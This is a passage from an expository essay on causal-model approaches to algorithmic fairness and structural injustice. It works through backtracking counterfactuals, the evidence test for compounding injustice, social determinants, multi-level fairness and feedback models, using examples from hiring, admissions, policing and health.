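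Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, worked out how to calculate the second kind of answer. Besides a causal model, the analyst needs a similarity measure P_B(u\*|u), which gives the probability of each alternative set of background factors u\* for someone whose actual factors are u. The calculation has three steps:

1. Cross-world abduction: weight every pair of actual and alternative background factors by P(u) × P_B(u\*|u). Keep only the pairs in which the actual factors produce what we observed and the alternative factors produce the imagined outcome.
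2. Marginalisation: add up the weights over the actual factors, which leaves a probability for each alternative set.
3. Prediction: put the alternative factors into the original equations and calculate all the other variables.

Unlike the method behind counterfactual fairness, this one has no action step, so the analyst never deletes an equation.

Their numerical example has three variables. To make it concrete, let X be the quality of a pupil's school, Y her exam result and Z her first salary, with

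X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z.

We observe school quality X = 1, exam result Y = 2 and salary Z = 2, so her background factors are 1, 1 and −1. Suppose her exam result had been 3. If somebody had changed only the result, her school would be the same and her salary would be 3. Under backtracking, many different histories could have produced that result. If her effort U_Y had been 2, her salary would again be 3. If her school's quality had been 2, her salary would be 4, because the school also affects pay directly. If school and effort had each supplied half of the improvement, her salary would be 3.5.

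The similarity measure determines which of these histories is more likely. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors use normal distributions centred on the actual factors, with variance σ_X² for the school and σ_Y² for effort. The expected quality of the school is then 1 + r/(1 + r), where r = σ_X²/σ_Y², which is 1.5 if the variances are equal. An analyst who thinks that schools hardly ever change will choose a small r and conclude that a better result would have come almost entirely from the pupil. People who argue about structural injustice often disagree about whether a better result would have come from the school or the pupil, and here the answer follows from the assumed variances.

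De Aguas and Jullum (2026) point out in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that data on what actually happened do not generally reveal the right similarity measure. They want analysts to state which background factors may change and to report results for several measures. They trained a classifier to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and studied 200 people for whom it predicted a lower income. When every background factor could change regardless of its actual value, these people's average probability of getting the favourable prediction in the alternative world was 8.9 per cent. When the alternative factors had to stay close to the actual ones, it was 5.1 per cent. When only the factor behind education could change, the corresponding figures were 7.6 and 3.2 per cent.

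### Opportunity and effort in hiring

Bynum and colleagues divide the background factors into mutable ones, which a person could change, and immutable ones, such as group membership, which keep their actual values. In their simplest similarity measure, they redraw each mutable factor from its distribution in the whole population.

The analyst also chooses an opportunity set S, which contains the changeable characteristics that represent opportunity for the decision in question. A person's opportunity to get outcome y\* is the distribution

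P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a),

where asterisks mark the alternative world. It describes what her qualifications would be like in the worlds where she gets that outcome as a member of her own group.

Their main example is an employer who offers a job to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. Let A = 1 for majority members, who make up half of the applicants. The qualification score X has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and an applicant is qualified if her score is above 0. If we draw scores afresh, a minority applicant gets an offer only in worlds where her score is positive, and her average score in those worlds is about 0.8. A majority applicant gets an offer in every world, so her average score is 0.

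Bynum and colleagues define individual equality of counterfactual opportunity as the requirement that each person's distribution match the population's, for every outcome y\*:

P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*).

The employer violates this criterion. Across the whole population, two thirds of the imagined offers go to people with positive scores, but the share is 100 per cent for a minority applicant and half for a majority applicant. A group version of the criterion compares the two groups directly. The question of what would explain a majority applicant's rejection has no answer, because this employer would not reject her whatever her qualifications.

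Required effort is the distance between a person's actual characteristics s and those she would have in the worlds where she gets the other outcome:

effort = L(s, P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a)).

The analyst chooses the cost function L. Suppose two applicants both score −1. The majority applicant already has an offer, while the minority applicant needs to gain at least 1 point. If L is the average change, and her alternative scores are normally distributed around her actual score with variance 1, her required effort is about 1.5 points. Equality of effort between groups requires the corresponding distance to be the same for each group as a whole.

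This employer also violates counterfactual fairness, since an unqualified minority applicant would have got the job as a majority member. But the two approaches can disagree. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a model can be counterfactually fair and still make it harder for one group than for another to reverse a bad decision. In an earlier workshop abstract, *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich put their idea as a question to the person affected: would changing your predicted outcome place an "undue burden" on you?

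### Why a random decision can fail the test

Bynum and colleagues tested their criteria on simulated job applicants, with age group as the protected attribute. In the first scenario, both qualifications had the same distribution in each age group. In the second, age-related circumstances affected one of the qualifications, as unequal access to training might, and the group averages differed by 1 point. They fitted linear regressions to 500 applicants at a time, using different sets of variables. In the first scenario, every model that used only mutable variables satisfied individual equality of opportunity. In the second, no model did, and even a predictor that gives random answers fails.

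A random prediction carries no information about qualifications, so the worlds in which a person gets a good prediction include every level of qualification that her circumstances allow. This range differs between the age groups before anyone makes a decision, and the employer cannot remove the difference by changing its hiring rule. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness here would require changing the process that made the qualifications unequal. A lottery would satisfy most fairness criteria, so this criterion detects a disadvantage that they miss.

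Whether a model passes depends on the opportunity set. If the analyst considers the imbalance morally acceptable and leaves that qualification out of the set, a model can pass by using neither the qualification nor the age-related circumstances.

The results for effort were less clear. Changing an outcome took more effort in the unbalanced scenario when effort was measured for each person, but often took more in the balanced scenario when it was measured by group. An auditor who reported only group figures could therefore rank the two scenarios in the wrong order for most of the people in them.

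The law school data gave a similar result for opportunity. In a sample of 5,000 students, Bynum and colleagues compared a random predictor, one that used all the data, one that ignored race and sex, and a counterfactually fair one. When they counted the LSAT score as part of opportunity, all four predictors failed. The counterfactually fair predictor corrects its output for the effect of race on LSAT scores, but the scores themselves remain unequal.

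### What stays the same in every imagined world

Because backtracking replaces no equations, it does not need modularity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that the answers depend only on which outcomes each set of background factors produces, so models whose arrows point in different directions can give identical backtracking answers. For example, one model might have poverty causing bad schools, another bad schools causing poverty, and a third a common cause of both. This helps an analyst who doubts that schooling is an effect of race, but it is a disadvantage for a government deciding whether to spend money on schools or on incomes, since the three models support different policies.

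The thick view of race is also a problem for the method. If schooling is part of what race is, then changing a student's schooling may also change her race, and somebody has to decide how much of her schooling can change before that happens.

A more important limit is that the imagined worlds all have the same social mechanisms as ours. In the earlier score example, counterfactual fairness removes the 2-point deduction from the student who scored 6. Backtracking keeps the deduction, so she could have scored 8 only if her ability had been 10 instead of 8. Required effort therefore measures how much more she would have to do under present conditions, not what she would have scored under fairer ones. Bynum and colleagues reserve the mutable category for what an individual can change, which excludes her school's funding, though an analyst could treat that funding as a background factor and let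 it vary.

Institutions might also mistake these measures for advice. Researchers use the word "recourse" for changes a person can make to reverse an automated decision. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) warns that recommending such changes without regard to people's constraints may present structural disparities as individual failures. The same recommendation can also be much harder for some people to follow than for others. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) notes that retaking a test is easy for a student who can pay for tutoring but hard for one who lacks money and time. The cost function L could include such differences if somebody measured them. Even then, it would measure the poorer student's heavier burden without identifying who ought to lift it.

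### Compounding injustice

The second proposal starts from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument, in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), that accurate data can be morally troubling. If managers underrate women, better data would correct the mistake, but if unjust schools have left some applicants with fewer skills, more accurate data will only record that result more precisely.

On her account, an actor compounds an earlier injustice if it takes that injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting, and thereby makes the victim's harm worse. She gives three main examples:

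- Amy is a victim of domestic abuse, which raises her risk of dying, so a life insurer charges her more.
- Aliyah went to an unjustly underfunded school, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills.
- Darnell has a low salary because employers discriminate against Black applicants. A lender replaces income with credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have damaged all of these too.

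Making a victim of injustice worse off does not necessarily compound the injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts Hellman's case of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor weakened by a robbery. Opening there adds to the harm of the robbery, but it compounds the injustice only if the competitor's difficulties were a reason for choosing that location. Hellman regards compounding an injustice as a weighty reason against an action, but one that other reasons can outweigh. She thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more, but that in hiring or lending the principle may help only applicants just below the cut-off.

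Loi and colleagues agree that crime forecasts compound injustice, because crime that segregation and disinvestment helped cause becomes a reason to expose residents to more policing. But they think the cameras do too, because footage also leads officers to crimes with unjust causes in the same neighbourhoods. Hellman's principle therefore counts against both systems and cannot explain why the forecasts seem less fair.

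Hellman could reply that her principle is only one reason among others, so the need to stop an assault already under way could outweigh it more easily than a forecast could. This would justify treating the two systems differently, but only on grounds of urgency. Loi and colleagues think the evidence also differs.

Eidelson argues that accurate selection is harmful when it reinforces inequalities by race or sex, because these patterns encourage stereotypes and concentrate disadvantage. The harm would be as great if the pattern had arisen innocently, so his objection does not depend on knowing the pattern's history. But it does not distinguish the two policing systems either if both send the same number of patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

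### The evidence test

Loi and colleagues propose what they call the Counterfactual Independence Principle. It asks whether a piece of evidence E would still be informative about an outcome O in a nearby world without the relevant injustices. They suggest four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes E informative about O.
2. Decide whether the mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without it, and ask whether E would still be informative there.
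4. If so, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

The mechanism behind the crime forecasts runs from redlining through segregation, disinvestment, underfunded schools and lack of jobs to concentrated poverty and crime. Without redlining and segregation, violent crime would probably be spread more evenly, and last year's locations would be a poor guide to where it will happen next. The forecasts therefore fail the test. Camera footage passes because a camera records a crime when light from the scene reaches its lens, which would happen in a just society too.

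Some forecasts pass the test. Pickpockets would go to busy stations even in a just city, because crowds are distracted, so past thefts at a station pass. So does a series of burglaries on one block, which suggests that another may follow within days. A tool can fail the test even if it assesses individuals. Tools that predict reoffending often use earlier arrests, addresses and employment, and Loi and colleagues expect these facts to lose much of their predictive value in a just society.

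Loi and colleagues give no way to calculate the result, but a small causal model can illustrate what a calculation might involve. Suppose that a district has 10 crimes a year on average, plus 30 if unjust policies deprived it of investment and 15 if it has a busy station. Last year's figures predict this year's because these conditions persist. If an analyst intervenes to remove the effects of the unjust policies everywhere, last year's figures still identify the districts with stations, but they no longer distinguish between the districts without them. The crime records as a whole have lost most, but not all, of their predictive value. The test requires a yes-or-no answer, but Loi and colleagues do not specify how much value evidence may lose before it fails.

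### Treatment, punishment and support

Three medical cases show what the test is sensitive to. In each, an algorithm helps allocate a scarce drug by predicting who will benefit.

In one case, a genetic variant makes the drug less effective. This would be just as true in a just society, so the evidence passes. In another, the drug works less well in patients with type 2 diabetes, which is more common in marginalised communities because of unequal access to healthy food and preventive care. This evidence also passes, because a just society would have fewer such patients but the drug would still work less well in each of them. In the last case, low income and unstable housing predict poor results because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store their medicine. This evidence fails, because poverty would no longer predict poor results if access to care were equal.

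The diabetes case shows how narrow the evidence test is. Injustice helped make these patients ill, and denying them the drug worsens their situation, so Hellman's principle counts against denying it. The denial still passes the evidence test, which covers only the link between the illness and the drug's effect. Loi and colleagues defend the distinction on practical grounds. A hospital can solve the housing problem by providing transport or a case manager, but no such support will make the drug work better in a patient with diabetes. They want policymakers to address the causes of the illness instead.

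A failed test is a reason for caution if an institution uses the evidence punitively, for example to send more patrols or restrict someone's liberty, but a further reason to act if it uses the evidence supportively. When injustice has raised a community's risk of diabetes, a clinic has an especially good reason to offer prevention programmes there. A city could likewise use its crime records to decide where to install street lighting or fund community mediation.

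Some responses fall in between. Loi and colleagues note that residents may experience police officers as helpful neighbours or as outside enforcers, so even a patrol is not always punitive.

The evidence test and backtracking describe different parts of an injustice. Suppose a woman is refused a loan because of her low income and her postcode. A backtracking analysis could estimate how much more she would have to earn to get the loan while living in the same segregated city, and whether applicants from other groups would need a smaller increase. The evidence test is whether her postcode would predict default in a city without segregation. Neither method estimates what she would earn in that city.

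### Would removing segregation change everything else?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that nobody can change race while keeping everything else fixed. The same objection may apply to removing segregation, because segregation affects schools, jobs, family wealth, politics and policing.

Loi and colleagues reply that this proves too much, because it would mean that we can never assess any causal relation apart from structural injustice. They list five kinds of mechanism that can make evidence informative: physical ones, such as a camera's optics; biological ones, such as how the body processes a drug; patterns of behaviour, such as those of crowds; social mechanisms that do not depend on injustice, such as supply and demand; and social mechanisms that do, such as racial segregation. Only the last kind has to disappear in the imagined society. A critic might still object that we cannot know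 what such a society would be like, but Loi and colleagues answer that we need only reasonable confidence, based on evidence and causal theory. For example, they think we can be almost certain that eyewitnesses would still report what they saw, and that postcodes would probably stop predicting whether people repay loans.

The reply works for cameras, genes and eyewitnesses, because we understand these mechanisms well and they hardly depend on how a city is organised. It is weaker for postcodes, because even without racial segregation, house prices might separate rich and poor people into different districts, and postcodes would then still predict repayment. Whether postcodes pass the test depends on whether the analyst also considers economic segregation unjust and removes it from the imagined city. The list of mechanisms does not settle this. In Young's account of segregation, landlords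 and investors who respond to falling prices help to keep neighbourhoods poor, so supply and demand is part of how the injustice works.

The verdict also depends on how far back the imagined society departs from ours, which Loftus calls temporal depth. Loi and colleagues sometimes describe a world in which redlining and segregation never happened, and it is hard to regard that world as close to ours. If the imagined society had ended the injustice only last year, one year's crimes might still predict the next year's for a long time, and the forecasts would pass the test.

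## Neighbourhoods, institutions and feedback in causal models

Segregation is a fact about a city, but the causal graphs that researchers use to test fairness usually describe one person: her race, her test score, her income and the decision about her. Such a graph has no variable for a school or a polluted street that she shares with thousands of others. It also leaves out interference, where one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. And it cannot show people changing a place, as when wealthy families leave a district and its schools lose funding.

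### One score, two districts

In the earlier score example, each member of the disadvantaged group loses 2 points. Suppose instead that 2 points is only the average loss. Two thirds of the members live in a poor district, where bad schools lower every pupil's score by 3 points, and the rest live elsewhere and lose nothing. A college that knows only the average and adds 2 points to every member's score will get every score wrong. Members from the poor district are still 1 point short, and the others get 2 points too many. These errors cancel out across the group, so a comparison of group averages would not reveal them.

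Adding the district to the graph solves this problem. Let D = 1 for residents of the poor district and 0 for everyone else, so that X = U − 3D. Group membership influences D because of segregation. The college can now give 3 points to group members from the poor district and none to group members from elsewhere.

But some people from the other group live in the poor district too. Suppose one of them, a boy with an ability of 8, scores 5. Segregation pushes the disadvantaged group into this district, so as a member of that group he would presumably also have lived there and scored 5. If the college predicts a grade of 2.5, half his score, the prediction does not depend on his group. Counterfactual fairness therefore permits it, even though the district's schools held him back just as they did his neighbours. Counterfactual fairness also permits a prediction of 4, half his ability, but gives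 the college no reason to prefer it.

### Variables that describe places

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that researchers should measure the conditions in such districts directly. (Kasirzadeh, who had earlier criticised counterfactual fairness for its view of race, is a co-author.) They define a social determinant as a variable that meets three conditions:

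1. It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood, an institution or a policy, and everyone in that context has the same value.
2. Social forces, such as the allocation of resources, largely explain why it differs between contexts. Pollution can qualify if it follows social patterns.
3. If it is an average or total over individuals, the boundaries of the context do not depend on the characteristics of the people inside.

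They apply the definition to five variables that redlining has entangled with one another.

| Variable | Describes a context? | Shaped by social forces? | Independent boundaries? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | No | – | – | Protected attribute |
| Zip code | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| Racial composition of a redlined district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for a protected attribute |
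| Racial composition of a zip code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
| School funding per pupil in a zip code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |

A zip code is only a label for an area, but a government can improve the schools or the air there.

The third condition is the most debatable. It stops an analyst from grouping people by race and treating the group as a place. But if officials drew a school district's boundary to keep poor families out, the condition would also rule out average parental income in that district as a social determinant, even though the boundary is part of the injustice. School funding could still count, since it is not an average of the residents' own characteristics.

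A causal graph can already include the district as a step between race and the outcome, as D does in the score example. Tang and colleagues object that this treats the district as a fixed consequence of a person's race, when a government could change it. They are partly right. D captures how a pupil's race can influence which district she lives in, but her race does not influence how bad the district's schools are, so nothing in the graph explains the 3 points. An analyst who wants to explain or reduce them needs variables for the district itself. Tang and colleagues accept that adding these variables would extend causal fairness methods without contradicting them.

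They also warn that a lender could use neighbourhood data as legal cover for racial discrimination. They would therefore allow social determinants only in audits by default, and require a documented justification for using them in decisions about individuals, as when a college awards points by district.

### A racial quota in two regions

A model of college admissions in the same paper concerns policies that target race without regard to place. Applicants come from a rich region or a poor one, and belong to a minority or a majority. A larger share of the minority than of the majority comes from the poor region. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared, in that at least as large a share of them reaches any given score. Within each region, minority and majority applicants are equally prepared on the same measure. A selective college reserves some of its seats for the minority.

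Let η be the minority's share of places divided by its share of applicants, and let η′ be the same ratio for the majority. If F_rich(q) and F_poor(q) are the shares of each region's applicants who pass a cut-off q, the theorem states that majority applicants from the poor region face a stricter cut-off than minority applicants from the rich region unless

max_q F_rich(q)/F_poor(q) ≥ η/η′.

Suppose that 200 minority and 800 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and that the college reserves 30 for the minority instead of the proportional 20. Then η = 1.5 and η′ = 0.875, so the ratio on the right is about 1.7. The college admits 15 per cent of the minority and 8.75 per cent of the majority, so a minority applicant from the rich region must be in that region's top 15 per cent, and a majority applicant from the poor region must be in its top 8.75 per cent. If 20 per cent of the rich region's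 applicants could pass the poor region's cut-off for majority applicants, the majority applicant needs a lower score than the minority applicant. If the regions are more alike and only 12 per cent could pass it, the majority applicant needs a higher score, despite having attended worse schools.

Enlarging the quota or narrowing the gap between the regions makes this outcome more likely. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, because the policy creates new disadvantage as conditions improve. The paradox would weaken if the two regions were equally good, because living in one rather than the other would bring no disadvantage and the stricter cut-off would apply to every majority applicant equally. People might still object to the quota, but not because of where applicants live.

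The result also depends on the college admitting the same share of each group from both regions, an assumption that appears only in the proof. With a single cut-off for each group, even a proportional quota would require a lower cut-off for the minority, because more of its members come from the poor region. Majority applicants from that region would then face the higher cut-off, however unequal the regions were. Since race affects preparation only through region in this model, a policy that targets race is bound to miss some of the people it should help. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out discrimination within regions and schools. Including it would strengthen the case for considering race.

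The Supreme Court ruled racial quotas in American college admissions unconstitutional in 1978 and effectively banned other race-conscious admissions in 2023. Some states instead guarantee places to the best students at every high school, as Texas does for the top 10 per cent. In the model, such a plan moves places from the rich region to the poor one, regardless of the applicants' race.

### Incomes and cancer screening

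Census data suggest that people of the same race and sex can have very different incomes in different places. Tang and colleagues used a 2023 census sample from California and grouped its areas, each with at least 100,000 residents, by the Area Deprivation Index, a measure of neighbourhood disadvantage. African American women had a median annual income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A correction based only on race and sex would treat all these women alike.

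The figures do not show that the areas caused the difference. The index measures socioeconomic disadvantage, so areas where people earn little tend to rank badly by definition, and women who earn more can afford to live elsewhere. A randomised experiment that Tang and colleagues cite is better evidence that where people live affects them. It helped families to move, and researchers observed improvements in physical health.

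The same team also tested how demographic parity affects differences between places. They trained models to predict income from census data and enforced parity between racial groups. In one model, this cut the overall racial gap in favourable predictions from 14 percentage points to 2.5, but a gap of 9.8 points remained within the most deprived areas. The model gave favourable predictions to 72.5 per cent of African Americans in the least deprived areas and 50.4 per cent in the most deprived. Adding the deprivation index as an input did not reliably reduce the racial gaps. Tang and colleagues propose social determinant parity, which would compare predictions between places directly. Like demographic parity, it would not distinguish a biased prediction from an accurate prediction of an unequal outcome.

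Their medical study used records from OSF HealthCare, an American health system with urban and rural patients. The data cover about 54,000 screening mammograms of some 45,000 patients from 2012 to 2022. White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening over three years later, on average, than white women in the least deprived areas, and almost five years later at the median. The health system uses one guideline everywhere, so different medical advice does not explain the delay. Poor transport or a lack of clinics might explain it. So might an older population in the deprived areas, because simply comparing ages at first screening does not rule that out.

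To estimate the benefit of earlier screening, Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 women in each kind of area, using national incidence rates to determine who developed cancer and when. They then allocated 10,000 new screenings to the deprived area. With that area's existing ages at first screening, 1,367 women were first screened in time for early detection. Using the better-off area's ages raised the number to 1,461, about 7 per cent more. The simulation changes the ages directly and has no variable for buses or clinics, so a health authority could not use it to decide whether to add either. Tang and colleagues say they make no causal claim about structural barriers.

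### Protecting the place as well as the person

The boy in the poor district would get his 3 points back if the college treated the district itself as a protected attribute. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (Mhasawade and Chunara, 2021) develops a criterion of this kind. Under this criterion, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had both she and her surroundings been advantaged. Like path-specific fairness, the method removes only effects along pathways that the analyst considers unfair.

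Suppose that both an individual attribute A and a disadvantaged neighbourhood P affect a person's health habits I, which then affect an outcome Y:

I = αA + βP + …, Y = γI + ….

If the pathway through I is unfair, the prediction for someone with both disadvantages needs a correction of γα + γβ. Correcting for the individual attribute alone leaves γβ uncorrected.

In a simulation with similar equations, correcting only for the individual attribute left a large average difference of 0.7 to 0.9 between actual and counterfactual predictions. Treating the neighbourhood as one more individual attribute did no better, because that model omitted the neighbourhood's influence on the other attribute. Correcting at both the individual and neighbourhood levels removed almost all of the difference, but lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 91.5 per cent.

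The test on real data was weaker. Mhasawade and Chunara used the Adult data set, a standard benchmark that contains no addresses, so they used nationality to represent the social environment, with sex and marital status as individual attributes. Accuracy was 77.9 per cent when they corrected for all three and 78.9 per cent when they corrected for sex alone. But nationality is weak evidence about the schools or clinics near a person's home, and under Tang and colleagues' definition it would probably count as the person's own attribute.

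The method assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph, that all its equations are linear and that it has no loops. The last assumption rules out average neighbourhood income, an obvious feature of a poor district, because each resident's income affects the average, and the average can affect the schools and jobs on which residents' incomes depend. Tang and colleagues allow such averages as social determinants, but they don't supply a causal model that can handle the loop.

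### Resources that spill over between schools

A government can also improve a place instead of correcting for it, and then one decision may affect many people. Kusner, Russell and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017, took up this problem in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (2019). They imagine two equally qualified neighbours, a man from the racial majority and a woman from a minority. A housing agency can pay for one of them to move somewhere with better transport. If the man moves, others leave too, and property prices in the old neighbourhood fall. Five years later he earns $100,000 and she earns $10,000. If she moves instead, he earns $60,000 and she earns $50,000. The total is $110,000 either way, so an agency that cares only about the total has no reason to choose her.

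They therefore limit what they call counterfactual privilege, the amount by which someone's expected benefit exceeds what it would have been with a different race:

E[Y_i(a_i, z)] − E[Y_i(a′, z)] < τ.

Here z lists the treatments that everyone receives, a_i is person i's actual race, a′ is any other race and τ is the limit. Both expectations are also conditional on what we know about person i. If τ is zero, the agency must help the woman. The limit applies only to advantages, because a limit on the absolute difference would also penalise people who would have done better with a different race.

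The main application uses 345 high schools in New York City. An education department wants more students to take college entrance exams and can pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of the schools. Students may attend classes at any of the five nearest schools, so a new teacher also benefits neighbouring schools, though more distant schools benefit less. Without a limit on privilege, the method assigned all but two of the teachers to majority-white schools. Under a strict limit, it assigned them to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools.

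To calculate a school's privilege, Kusner and colleagues imagine that all of its students belonged to one race. This raises the same difficulty as the white neighbourhood "otherwise identical" to a Black one, since it is unclear how much of the school's history should change too. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, also notes that if a treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, no way of distributing it can reduce anyone's privilege, so policymakers need to find a better treatment.

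In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) model a racial group as a set of people who need not share any attribute, so they do not have to imagine a change of race. The analyst measures what she considers an unfair gap between groups, then searches for the interventions that would reduce it most.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2023) give a small example in their lecture slides, *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality + Counterfactuals for the Future*. An employer can set up a booth at one of two university career fairs, and students may visit either fair. Now, 7.9 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men apply for its jobs. A booth at the first university would raise these rates to 15.7 and 24 per cent, and a booth at the second would raise them to 15 and 21 per cent. The first booth would attract more applicants of both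 sexes than the second, but only the second would narrow the gap between women's and men's application rates, from about 8 percentage points to 6.

Bynum and colleagues then applied their method to 490 New York schools, of which 100 could receive a calculus teacher. About 25 per cent of Black, Hispanic and Native American students took entrance exams, compared with 40 per cent of Asian students. Disparity, measured as the sum of the gaps between all pairs of seven racial categories, started at 1.429. The 2019 method raised it to 1.435, while their method lowered it to 1.386, or to 1.394 with a rule that no group may end up worse off.

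Even the best allocation therefore reduced the disparity by only 3 per cent, although a fifth of the schools received a teacher. Without the extra rule, exam-taking also fell by 1.35 per cent among students of two or more races. Calculus lessons seem unlikely to discourage students from going to college, so this fall may come from an error in the fitted equations. Schools that teach calculus may differ from others in many ways, and one year's data cannot separate the effect of the lessons from these differences. When Bynum and colleagues grouped students by sex as well as race, the method also selected a noticeably different set of schools.

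### How people respond to a prediction

Decisions also affect people's later behaviour and circumstances. A student who expects a college to reward certain results may study harder for them, and someone who gets a loan she cannot repay will have a worse credit record. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the prediction Ŷ in the definition of counterfactual fairness with Y′, a person's later outcome after she has responded to the prediction.

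They prove that ordinary counterfactual fairness cannot achieve this if the present outcome depends on the protected attribute and people respond only by changing their background factors. The student in the original score example has a grade of 3, would have had a 4 in the other group, and gets a fair prediction of 4 in both worlds. If this prompts her to raise her ability by 1 point in both worlds, her grades become 3.5 and 4.5, so the gap is still 1 point.

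Zuo and colleagues close the gap by giving people different incentives. They assume that each person changes her background factors in the direction that raises her prediction fastest, and changes them more when the prediction rises more steeply. Their predictor includes the square of the outcome she would have had in the other group. If her group membership holds her back, she would have had a better outcome in the other group, so her prediction rises more steeply and she improves more. With the right coefficient, the later outcomes are equal in both worlds.

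In simulated data, the new predictor left no average gap in later outcomes, whereas an ordinary predictor and a counterfactually fair one both left a gap of 1.296. On the law school data, with sex as the protected attribute, the new predictor reduced an already tiny gap from 0.026 to zero. Zuo and colleagues assumed, rather than observed, that the students would respond by increasing their "knowledge" according to the formula.

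In the score example, the method leaves the 2-point deduction in place, so the student can reach the same grade as her counterpart only by raising her ability by an extra 2 points. The criterion counts this result as fair because the later grades are equal, even though she had to do more work to offset the disadvantage.

### When the district changes too

Lookahead fairness applies to one person over one time step. Young's account of segregation covers generations, so a model of it needs a separate variable for each year.

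Let L_t be the number of points that the poor district costs its pupils in year t. Suppose that half of each year's loss carries over to the next, because lower scores lead to lower earnings and less local tax for schools. A state funding rule that favours richer districts adds another 1.5 points every year:

L_{t+1} = ½L_t + 1.5.

A loss of 3 points then persists indefinitely. A college that corrects individual applicants' scores does not change this loss unless enough of them return and pay taxes in the district. If a large one-off grant cuts the loss to zero, it rises to 1.5 points the next year, 2.25 the year after, and eventually almost 3 again. If the state changes its funding rule so that the rule adds only 0.5 points a year, the loss falls gradually to 1 point and stays there. A model of a single year's applicants could not distinguish these policies.

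The equation is easy to write but hard to estimate. Kusner and colleagues noted in 2018 that modelling how predictions change society would require data over time, many assumptions about social dynamics, or both.

### Requirements and data

Each extension improves on a graph of one person's attributes, but meets only some of the six requirements for representing structural injustice.

| Extension | What it adds | Data it needs |
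|---|---|---|
| District variables and multi-level fairness | A shared environment | Where each person lives, conditions there, and the causal links between place and person |
| Allocation with spillovers | A shared environment and interference | Resources and outcomes at each institution, links between institutions, and the effect of the resource |
| Reducing measured gaps | The same, without a counterfactual about race | The same, with outcomes recorded separately for each group |
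| Lookahead fairness | One step of change over time | How people respond to predictions |
| Yearly model of a district | Persistence and constraints that reinforce one another | The same places and people over many years |

None of them defines groups by their relations to one another. The New York models include distances between schools, but no equation represents a landlord's power over a tenant or an employer's power over a worker. Representing such positions would require records of who rents from whom and who works for whom, and a model of what each side can do to the other.

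These models also mostly leave out the unintended joint effects of many agents. In the school and housing examples, a single public body distributes a resource and anticipates the consequences. A model of disinvestment would need a decision rule for every kind of agent, and data from before and after conditions changed.

In each case, the judgement that a result is wrong comes from outside the equations. School funding is a social determinant whether or not it is distributed justly, so someone has to decide beforehand which gaps or pathways are unfair.

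Better data on places would also put privacy at risk, since detailed information about a small area can identify the people who live there. Tang and colleagues suggest keeping exact addresses in restricted storage and giving model-builders only summary measures, such as a deprivation index. But summaries for large areas can hide the conditions an analyst is looking for. A poor district of 5,000 people would barely affect the average for a census area of 100,000.

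## Which parts of injustice a causal model leaves to moral and political judgement

Suppose an analyst had a complete and correct causal model of the poor district whose schools lower every pupil's score by 3 points. She could predict how scores would respond to any change in funding, housing or taxes, but the model would not show that the loss is unjust. In the yearly model of that district, part of each year's loss came from a state funding rule. If that part had come from natural arsenic in the groundwater instead, the equation and the lasting loss of 3 points would be the same.

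A complete model would identify which of these was the cause. But concluding that the loss is unjust requires a moral premise, for example that a state owes every child an equally good school. Someone who thinks that districts paying more tax are entitled to better schools could accept every equation and still reject that premise. Even if the cause was natural, a state that knew about the arsenic and did nothing might be acting unjustly. The facts do limit what people can reasonably claim. If funding had no effect on scores, critics of the funding rule would need a different complaint.

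### Injustice that is not about who gets what

Young thought injustice was mainly oppression and domination. Both involve unequal shares of goods, but they also involve decision-making procedures, the division of labour and culture, which she thought the language of distribution describes badly. A hospital could employ men and women in equal numbers as surgeons, nurses and cleaners, and pay them equally for the same job. The cleaners' job may still be designed to consist entirely of carrying out other people's plans. Managers may set shifts without asking the people who work them. Staff may also think that a good doctor never leaves early to collect a child, a norm that disadvantages many mothers.

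A manager's authority over a nurse's shifts is a relation between the two of them, not an amount of something that the manager has and the nurse lacks. One could call it an unequal distribution of power and respect, but that description leaves out who controls whom. If the hospital gave the nurse similar authority over a cleaner, she would have more power, but the manager would still control her shifts.

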